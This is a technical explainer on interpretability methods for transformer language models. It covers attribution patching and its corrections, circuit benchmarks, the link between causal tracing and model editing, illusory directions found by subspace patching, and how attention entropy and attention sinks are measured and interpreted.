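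The best result for Llama was an 82% reduction in error, but its error on factual recall barely changed. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

The correction saves time only when one calculation covers many components. The five-step version takes ten backward passes per head when computed one head at a time, while patching a head exactly takes one forward pass. Zhang and Wang describe a joint calculation for the one-step version, but it can include interactions between components that patching one component alone would leave out.

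Better estimates improve the list of important heads, mostly near the cutoff. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, and the corrected estimates found all 20. The head it missed, in layer 4, had the seventh-largest effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised it to 12th, and its reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it. On a task about completing years, five corrected steps raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%.

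### From a scan to a short list

These results support using estimates to decide where to measure:

1. Scan every component with attribution patching. Take the size of each estimate before averaging over prompts, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.
2. Flag the doubtful estimates, including small ones. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on the reliability score caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off.
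3. Patch the components with the largest estimates exactly, along with as many of the flagged ones as the budget allows.
4. Patch random groups of the remaining components. Kramár and colleagues use the results to put a statistical bound on the size of any effect that the scan missed.

Flagging is most useful for choosing what to patch. The reliability score already contains the quadratic term, so computing the score also gives the one-step correction. Path patching can then show how the shortlisted components affect one another.

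Exact patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many errors within one prompt have the same sign. They patched a small representative sample of neurons, took the median error, and shifted the estimates for all unpatched neurons by that amount. They used the rest of the computing budget to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, patching 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer this way gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

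The sample used to calculate the median error has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift nearly doubled the error on two of the three tasks. The shift may be unnecessary if the aim is only a short list of important neurons, because both approaches found nearly all of the top ten.

### Comparing methods on a benchmark

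Accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that the selected components can do the task together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, test this directly. Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked share, patches all the others with activations from a corrupted prompt, and measures faithfulness $f$, the recovery score for the circuit that remains. It repeats this for circuits of many sizes, with $k$ as the share of connections kept, and combines the results in two ways:

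$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly a circuit favours the right answer, so higher is better. Circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. The table gives CMD on the indirect object task.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
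| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with gradients at five points between the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The five-point version, which uses integrated gradients, did best on average across tasks and models. Ranking whole components did poorly, probably because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections. Information flow routes, an observational method that compares what one part writes with what another reads, usually beat random rankings but trailed attribution patching.

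Exact patching did surprisingly badly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the result. They also point out that it measures each connection while all the others are intact, whereas the benchmark removes many at once. Wu and colleagues saw a related problem with their own gradient method, which found more consistent circuits than integrated gradients but not reliably more faithful ones. They suggest that patching all the excluded connections together moves the model's activations away from those at which either method computed its scores.

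*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the benchmark, where entries improved on these baselines. Averaging the scores of several methods gave the strongest CPR, and dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples gave especially good CMD.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train the ranking on joint effects from the start. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many top-ranked components, patches the rest, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's answer. The method ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

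However, a circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, perhaps because they leave out components that suppress that answer. Arora and colleagues themselves list this as a flaw of the metric, along with the weight it gives to large circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which presents a competing method, traces most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR to faithfulness above 1. In that paper's comparison, Matryoshka Attribution had the best CPR and the worst CMD. The method is therefore a strong choice for finding components that promote an answer, but a high CPR is poor evidence that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

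## What a located component does and does not explain

A successful patch shows that an activation can affect the output, but researchers often conclude more, for example that the component performs the computation or stores the fact. To support that conclusion, they may edit the model at the same site and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to middle-layer MLPs and then rewrote facts by editing one of them.

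### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues tested this link one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how far restoring the MLPs around a given layer brought back the right answer. They then used ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, to insert a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They tried the edit at nine layers and scored each attempt by how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability it achieved:

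$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

Edits at a given layer generally did not work better for facts with a stronger trace there, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

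These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But this near-uniform success also counts against the location claim, because tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and edits elsewhere could still rewrite them. The link was also weak for other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases.

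Hase and colleagues then tried editing tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 further percentage points of the variance. The link was clearest when they added noise to the subject, as tracing does, and trained the model to give the right answer anyway.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing would then show which layers carry the fact in an ordinary run, while editing would show where a change can take effect. They conclude that successful editing does not confirm the tracing results, but not that those results are wrong.

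A later experiment suggests that editing is even weaker evidence of location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method used probes to choose 16 heads and added a fixed vector to each one's output. With that method, the chosen heads worked much better than random sets of 16. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as training across the whole model, but editing random sets often did too. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were as effective on their own, and none of the five had a high probe score.

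This experiment shows that a trained edit can create a behaviour at a site that had no special role in it. An edit therefore supports a location claim only if equally well-trained edits at other sites fail to create the behaviour. The experiment doesn't test patching directly, because probes selected the original heads.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Training can also mislead researchers who patch activations. A component's activation may carry several kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only its value along one direction. For a unit vector $v$, a source activation $h_s$ and a target activation $h_t$, the patched activation is

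$$h' = h_t + (h_s \cdot v - h_t \cdot v)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to search for the direction $v$ whose patch best produces the desired answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a direction can produce the answer by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first depends on the prompt, but no later component reads it, so it is *disconnected*. Later components read the second, and a positive value would favour "Rome", but it is 0 on every prompt, so it is *dormant*. The activation is (1, 0) for the Colosseum and (−1, 0) for the Louvre. Neither number helps the model answer, and the information it uses about the landmark is carried elsewhere.

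Now patch from the Colosseum into the Louvre along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds (1, 1) to the Louvre's activation:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value it never has in an ordinary run, and the output moves towards "Rome". Patching either number alone would have no effect, nor would patching the whole activation, which would give (1, 0).

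Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They looked for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. A 100% reduction would bring the average difference to zero.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
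|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, and further checks showed that the S-inhibition heads write to the patched direction. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This had an even larger effect, so the direction's success is weak evidence about what the real MLP computes.

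They expect such directions to be common in MLPs. In popular architectures, an MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which means that many combinations of neuron activations write nothing to the stream. The neurons also respond to whatever earlier heads have written to the stream, whether or not the model needs that response. An unused MLP between two communicating heads can therefore contain both a disconnected direction and a dormant one.

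This also offers an explanation for the editing results. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, and proved that each such patch has an equivalent weight edit of the kind ROME makes. Let $n$ be the neuron activations at the subject's last token. The patch changes the MLP's output there by some vector $a$. The same change results from

$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + b^{\top}a, \qquad \text{where } n\,b^{\top} = 1$$

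because $nW'_{\text{out}} = nW_{\text{out}} + a$. The edit applies at every token, unlike the patch, but in their tests this made almost no difference to the model's answers. An edit can thus change a fact through an MLP that never stored it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations will usually overlap with directions that later weights map to zero, so a direction can be real even if removing that overlap eliminates its effect.

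Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. For an input $x$, its three neurons have activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The third neuron clearly carries the signal, since patching it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. But the output rose to just 1.8 when they patched only the part of this direction that affects it, so the test would reject a direction that does carry the signal.

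That result depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than unit length. Rescaling it to unit length, as the formula for patching along a direction requires, raises the output to 5 again. But the same is true of the illusory direction in this network, so the toy example shows that the test can fail to separate genuine directions from illusory ones. This is a weaker objection than the one in the reply.

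Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that a logit difference can halve without changing any answer, for instance when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond that one component among several will rarely flip an answer alone. Wu and colleagues' own data support this response. No single head in layer 8 gave an accuracy above about 0%, although two of those heads are known to carry the position signal.

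The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces the source prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues would train each direction on many facts and test it on others.

The two groups agree on the main measurements in GPT-2 small, and Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. Part of the remaining dispute is about what the results are used for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) points out that a direction that reliably controls the output may be all someone needs for prediction or steering. That control is not enough to support a claim about how the model normally reaches its answer.

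### How often interventions use unnatural pathways

The other open question is how often this happens in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or causes changes that the researcher doesn't notice. Such departures are hard to avoid. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$, patching the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ into $(r, 0)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle even though both coordinate values occur naturally.

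*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* measures the problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off shows which interventions depended on them. On a pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons outside their usual range, they produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, so optimisation evidently finds such pathways when they exist.

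To look for natural examples, the researchers reran interventions while keeping every later neuron within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer. This restriction should weaken the answer if it relies on abnormal activity. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions failed the test. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% failed on subject-verb agreement, but only with a version of DAS that could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

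The low figures are reassuring about one kind of hidden pathway. The test was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, so it could have missed many such cases. Measuring how far the patched activation lay from natural ones was no substitute, because on the pronoun task two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on planted pathways.

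### Information that patching misses

Patching identifies components that drive the output, so it can miss information that the model represents but hardly uses. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for heads in Llama 3.1 that encode concepts such as "antonym". They gave the model example pairs in English, in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar for prompts that shared a concept, even when the format differed.

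They also scored the heads by activation patching, using corrupted prompts whose example pairs had no consistent relation. Many heads that encoded the concept had little causal effect. Adding more formats to the patching experiment hardly helped, since 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same.

The researchers summed the average outputs of the three best concept heads to get a "concept vector". This vector sometimes matched the right concept even when the model answered wrongly, so the model can apparently identify a relation without using it successfully. Adding the vector to prompts that mixed two tasks could steer the model towards the intended one. However, this worked best when the researchers multiplied the vector by ten, so it is weak evidence that the model uses the information at its normal strength. A low patching score for a single head may also be due to redundancy, where other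 heads can perform the same function.

### Separating sources from relays

Patching can also overstate the role of a component that only passes on a signal, because restoring that component can work as well as restoring the signal's source.

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses this by comparing a base model with a version of it trained to follow instructions. Both models receive the same input. The method copies one component's weights from the trained model into the base model and runs the rest of the base model as usual. Suppose training taught component A to produce a signal that component B could already copy. Transferring A's weights then restores the signal, but transferring B's does not, because B still has nothing to copy.

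They measure success inside the model rather than by the next word, because following an instruction affects the whole response. They average the change an instruction makes to the trained model's residual stream, then measure how far each transfer moves the base model's residual stream towards that average change. Their results suggest that components in early layers supply the signal, heads in middle layers gather and route it, and later components turn it into a response.

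Weight patching needs two models with the same architecture. The "source" it finds is where the extra training added an ability, which may be only part of what the ability depends on. A component that was already essential before that training and did not change would score zero. A component whose new weights are useful only together with changes elsewhere could also score zero.

### Causes that hide one another

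*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates several of these problems to older puzzles about causation. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock hard enough to break a bottle, and the rocks hit together, the bottle still breaks if either rock alone is removed, as with noising in an OR circuit. If Suzy's rock arrives first, removing it lets Billy's rock break the bottle instead, much as backup heads take over from name movers.

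Mueller acknowledges that researchers had not yet shown the simultaneous case in large language models. The effects of components with similar roles usually add up, so each component remains detectable.

Component A may also affect component B, and B may affect the output, even though changing A leaves the output the same. Similarly, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker. A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output will omit A, and so miss part of how B works.

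Mueller found that a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M contained a feature for succession but nothing that explained how the model computed it. Mueller reran the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the output, and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

### More than one circuit can fit

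More than one circuit may reproduce a behaviour perfectly. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 interpretations of which logical operations its neurons performed.

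They also started with two candidate algorithms and then searched for places where the network could be implementing them. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, under a total of 159 different mappings onto the neurons.

Widening the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, perhaps because the tasks left less spare capacity. None of these networks was a transformer, so the counts are weak evidence of how many circuits fit a language model's behaviour. But they show that perfect scores on the usual tests can't establish that an explanation is unique.

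### Stronger tests

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a more demanding test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The researcher first states which properties of the input each component responds to, then replaces each component's activation with one from a different input that shares those properties. Components outside the explanation get activations from random inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

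Suppose a researcher claims that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. Swapping their outputs between "Mary and John … John" and "Alice and Bob … Bob" should then leave the logit difference unchanged, since the second name repeats in both. If the swap lowers the logit difference, the heads must pass on something else too. Path patching can test whether a set of paths is sufficient, but this swap also tests the claim about what those paths carry.

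Failing the test is more informative than passing it. An explanation in which a component responds to every detail of the input permits almost no swaps, so it passes easily but explains little. Errors can also cancel in the average, and the combination of activations may be unnatural, as with ordinary patching.

Held-out prompts are as useful here as they are for ablation, and Mueller recommends making them differ from the original prompts in controlled ways. They can expose a direction that is merely overfitted to one pair of facts. They did not expose the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 small, which still worked when Makelov and colleagues tested it on new names and a new sentence template. Patching the whole MLP exposed it, because the effect then vanished.

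## Attention entropy: how it is computed and what moves it

Patching and ablation need a separate run for every change a researcher wants to test, while attention entropy can be computed for every head at every position from one ordinary run. But very different attention patterns can have the same entropy, and a head's entropy can change even when its function stays the same.

### One row, one number

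Take the weights $a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,N}$ that a head gives to the $N$ positions visible from reading position $i$. Their Shannon entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{i,j}\,\ln a_{i,j}$$

where a weight of 0 contributes nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The entropy is 0 when one position has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when all positions have equal weight.

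In the Colosseum example from the first section, a head gave "Colosseum" a weight of 0.87 and three other words about 0.04 each. That row has an entropy of 0.53 nats. The effective number of positions, $\exp(H_i)$, is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally weighted positions that would have the same entropy, which is 1.7 in this example.

Dividing by the maximum gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1:

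$$\tilde{H}_i = \frac{H_i}{\ln N}, \qquad \exp(H_i) = N^{\tilde{H}_i}$$

Under the second formula, the same normalised entropy can correspond to different numbers of positions. In TabPFN, Gupta and colleagues found a head with a normalised entropy of 0.22 on two tasks, one with 4 visible positions and one with 35. The head attends to about 1.4 positions in the first task ($4^{0.22}$) and 2.2 in the second ($35^{0.22}$), which is more positions but a much smaller share of the total.

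Some studies use Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable order $\alpha$. Aizawa and Igaue (2026), in *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning*, define it as

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\ln\sum_{j} a_j^{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. The higher the order, the more the entropy depends on the largest weights. At order 2, the effective number of positions is $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, which gives 1.3 for the Colosseum row instead of 1.7.

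Researchers also use "entropy" for the model's uncertainty about the next token, which is different from these measures. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared attention entropy with this uncertainty over 97,995 generated tokens and found a correlation of only −0.19. A model can be confident or unsure about the next token whether it attends to few or many earlier ones.

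### Compute entropy first, then average

A head has one entropy for every reading position in every text, so researchers usually report an average. If a head attends wholly to position 1 in one text and wholly to position 2 in another, its entropy is 0 in both, and the average entropy is also 0. But if the researcher averages the two attention patterns before computing entropy, each position gets half the weight, and the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The head then appears to spread its attention over two positions, although it attends to only one in each text.

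Because entropy is a concave function, this mistake can only push the result up:

$$H\big(\text{average of the rows}\big) \;\ge\; \text{average of } H(\text{each row})$$

Gupta and colleagues warn against it and compute entropy for each sample before averaging. The same problem arises with heads. Li and colleagues average all the heads in a layer before computing entropy, as do Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. If 32 heads each attend wholly to a different token, every head has an entropy of 0, but the layer's entropy computed this way is 3.47 nats. This figure combines the spread within heads with the disagreement between them. It may be a useful measure of a layer, but it isn't comparable with an average of the heads' own entropies.

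A head's mean entropy can mislead even when it is computed correctly. If half of the head's rows each attend to one position and the other half spread evenly over 100, the mean entropy is 2.30 nats, or 10 effective positions, although no row attends to 10 positions.

### Context length and the causal mask

In a decoder, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the maximum entropy rises along the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so its entropy is always 0. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 100-token text has an average entropy of 3.64 nats, below $\ln 100 = 4.61$. Dividing the average by $\ln 100$ would give 0.79, even though the head is as diffuse as possible. To avoid this, researchers can divide each row's entropy by the logarithm of its number of visible positions, as Li and colleagues do, and leave out the first row.

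Normalising does not make entropy independent of length. The table compares two imaginary heads.

| Head | Measure | 10 positions | 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends evenly to everything | Entropy | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| | Normalised entropy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attends evenly to two tokens | Entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| | Normalised entropy | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Raw entropy is the better comparison for a head that attends to a fixed number of tokens, and normalised entropy is better for one that summarises the whole text. In each case, the other measure can change even when the head's behaviour does not.

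Extra text can also change what a head does. Suppose the relevant token scores 5 higher than every other token. It gets 60% of the attention among 100 positions but 1.5% among 10,000, because the softmax denominator then includes thousands of small terms that add up.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this dilution in a 345-million-parameter model trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, by adding earlier text while keeping the final tokens the same. Mean entropy rose from 4.44 nats at the training length to 7.07 at eight times that length, or from about 85 effective positions to 1,180. Normalised entropy also rose, from 0.49 to 0.64, so the higher maximum accounts for only part of the increase.

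They then multiplied the queries by a factor that grew slowly with position, reaching about 1.2 at the longest of these lengths. This sharpened the attention and halved the rise in entropy. On a test of finding one fact among similar ones, the model's accuracy at that length rose from 0% to 83%, so dilution was a large part of its problem with long texts.

Keeping entropy steady, however, does not ensure that a model reads the right text, because low entropy shows only that a head reads few positions. Hu and colleagues also tested two designs, HiLS and NSA, that select a fixed number of text blocks to read. At the same length, mean entropy had changed by only 0.20 nats in HiLS and 0.31 in NSA. But on the simplest retrieval task, at least one layer ranked the block with the needed fact first 98% of the time in HiLS, compared with 10% in NSA.

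*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing models of the same size with fewer, wider heads or more, narrower ones. After training on long texts, models with 256 and 512 dimensions per head had similar mean entropies, but those with 512 scored 41.2 on a retrieval benchmark and those with 256 scored 35.5. These are averages over three training runs that varied considerably, so the gap is uncertain.

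Longer inputs raise attention entropy, but *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on longer sequences had lower entropy at every input length tested. A difference in entropy between two models may therefore reflect how each was trained as much as what their heads do.

### The scale of the scores

Multiplying all the scores in the softmax by a constant changes the entropy without changing which position ranks first. In the Colosseum example, the scores were 0, 3, 0 and 0, and the entropy was 0.53 nats. Doubling the scores lowers it to 0.05, and halving them raises it to 1.11. In general, if $\beta$ multiplies the scores $s$,

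$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\text{Var}_a(s)$$

where the variance gives each position's score its attention weight. For positive $\beta$, larger scores can never raise the entropy.

Training can drive attention entropy too low. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues described entropy collapse, in which attention becomes extremely concentrated during training and the loss starts to oscillate or diverge. They countered it by constraining the model's weight matrices. Many newer models instead use QK norm, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them.

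That choice can hurt long-context performance. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 comparable models with about 7 billion parameters each. Removing QK norm from the Olmo 3 design and moving another normalisation step raised its score on a long-context benchmark by 6 points. The experiment changed two things at once and doesn't show that entropy was responsible. But it is a reason not to assume that attention scores are on the same scale in models with different normalisation.

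### What a sink does to the measurement

Many heads give much of their attention to one position, usually the first token, whatever it says. Such an attention sink can dominate the entropy. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 100 others:

$$H = -0.9\ln 0.9 - 100 \times 0.001\ln 0.001 = 0.79, \qquad \tilde{H} = \frac{0.79}{\ln 101} = 0.17$$

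By this measure, the head is highly selective. If the researcher removes the sink and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, each becomes 0.01 and the normalised entropy is 1.0, the maximum.

The reason is clear if we split the entropy into two parts. Write $s$ for the weight on the sink and $H_{\text{rest}}$ for the entropy of the other weights after rescaling:

$$H = \underbrace{-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)}_{\text{sink or not}} \;+\; (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

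At $s = 0.9$, the second part counts for only a tenth of its value. If the head put its remaining 0.1 on a single token, the normalised entropy would be 0.07 instead of 0.17. These two heads attend to the text very differently, but both would appear near the bottom of an entropy chart. Rényi entropy of order 2 separates them even less, giving 1.22 effective positions for the single-token head and 1.23 for the other.

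Removing the sink also loses information, because a head with 90% of its weight there has only 10% left for the rest of the text. Reporting the sink's weight alongside the entropy of the remaining positions is better. How much the head writes to the residual stream also depends on its value vectors, which the entropy calculation does not include.

Sinks can occur at positions other than the first token, so a researcher who removes only that token can miss some. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses entropy to find sinks that have moved, since entropy is near zero whenever one position receives almost all the attention weight. Entropy is also near zero when a head attends almost entirely to the one token relevant to its computation, so the researcher still has to check which position receives the weight.

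### Why models have sinks

One explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Attending to the first token is then a way of doing nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this explanation and credits Xiao and colleagues with discovering sinks. It reports that the first token sometimes gets 20% to 50% of the attention, even when it only marks the start of the text.

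The causal mask makes the first token a convenient choice. Every later position can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that its vector therefore never takes in information from other tokens. If every text begins with the same marker, that vector is the same in every text.

Other studies examine how sinks form. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token rises sharply at about layer 2, just as that token's vector becomes much longer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces sinks to a layer that greatly enlarges a few of the vector's entries, which are called massive activations. After that layer, the sink token's vector points in nearly the same direction for any input, so later heads can detect it easily. The paper argues that sinks result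 from this change rather than from the softmax.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by training 7-billion-parameter models of different designs from scratch. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common sinks are across heads, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Change to the model or its training | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
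|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current vector | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| A fixed gate on each head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Heads of 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| No training loss on roughly the first 1,000 positions | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

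In the second and third rows, sinks form without massive activations. In the last row, activations are ten times as large, but there are far fewer sinks. Massive activations are therefore one way to build a sink, probably the usual one in standard models, but they are not why models need sinks.

The gates are the best evidence for the idea that sinks let a head switch itself off when it has nothing to add. When a model could turn down each head according to the current input, sinks almost disappeared and the model predicted just as well. A fixed gate, which ignores the input, had little effect. Sun and colleagues also propose that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text by drawing attention away from distant tokens. That would explain why sinks became rare when the models trained only on predictions that had a long context.

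Sinks may also carry global information that affects the output. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work that argues this for models that process images and text. If sinks do carry such information, a researcher can't assume that attention to them is always wasted.

### Heads at either end of the scale

Previous-token heads have low entropy, as do induction heads when they find a repeat. Heads that are attending to a sink and contributing little also have low entropy. High-entropy heads include those that average over much of the text and those whose scores barely distinguish one token from another.

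In 2019, Clark and colleagues found both extremes of attention entropy in BERT. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention very broadly, so their output was roughly an average of the whole sentence. The researchers also found heads that attended mostly to a separator marker, and suggested that this was a way of doing nothing. BERT has no causal mask, so its entropies are not directly comparable with those of today's decoders. Vig and Belinkov charted entropy across the heads of GPT-2, a decoder, in the same year.

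Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, studied very low attention entropy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They call a head rigid if its entropy stays below 0.00001 throughout the input, so all positions but one together receive less than a millionth of its attention. In dynamic heads, entropy varies along the text. The same head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another.

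They used this to process long texts faster. Rigid heads read a small, fixed number of text blocks, while dynamic heads read more when their entropy changes sharply. Together with a method for discarding stored tokens, this made the models up to 2.39 times as fast on inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. Llama's average score on a long-text benchmark fell only from 48.94 to 48.55.

The threshold calls for some caution. To save time, Xu and colleagues calculate entropy from a summary of each text segment, built from the largest and smallest values in its queries and keys. These extreme values tend to enlarge the scores, which lowers the entropy. A head that is rigid by this measure may therefore have less concentrated attention over individual tokens.

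### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use entropy to predict whether a model has answered a question correctly. Their method, HeadEntropy, starts from how much each attention weight would change if its own score changed slightly. For weight $a_j$, that sensitivity is $a_j(1-a_j)$, and the sum over all positions is

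$$\sum_j a_j(1-a_j) = 1 - \sum_j a_j^2 = 1 - \exp(-H_2)$$

where $H_2$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2. Concentrated attention is hard to change, so further training would barely alter it. Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesise that such patterns reflect associations the model has learned well, while diffuse patterns suggest that an answer has less support in the training data.

To test this, they followed a small model, OLMo-2-1B, through five stages of training. On questions where the right answer had become much more probable, the sensitivity fell slightly more than on other questions. The difference was only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was in the predicted direction between every pair of successive stages.

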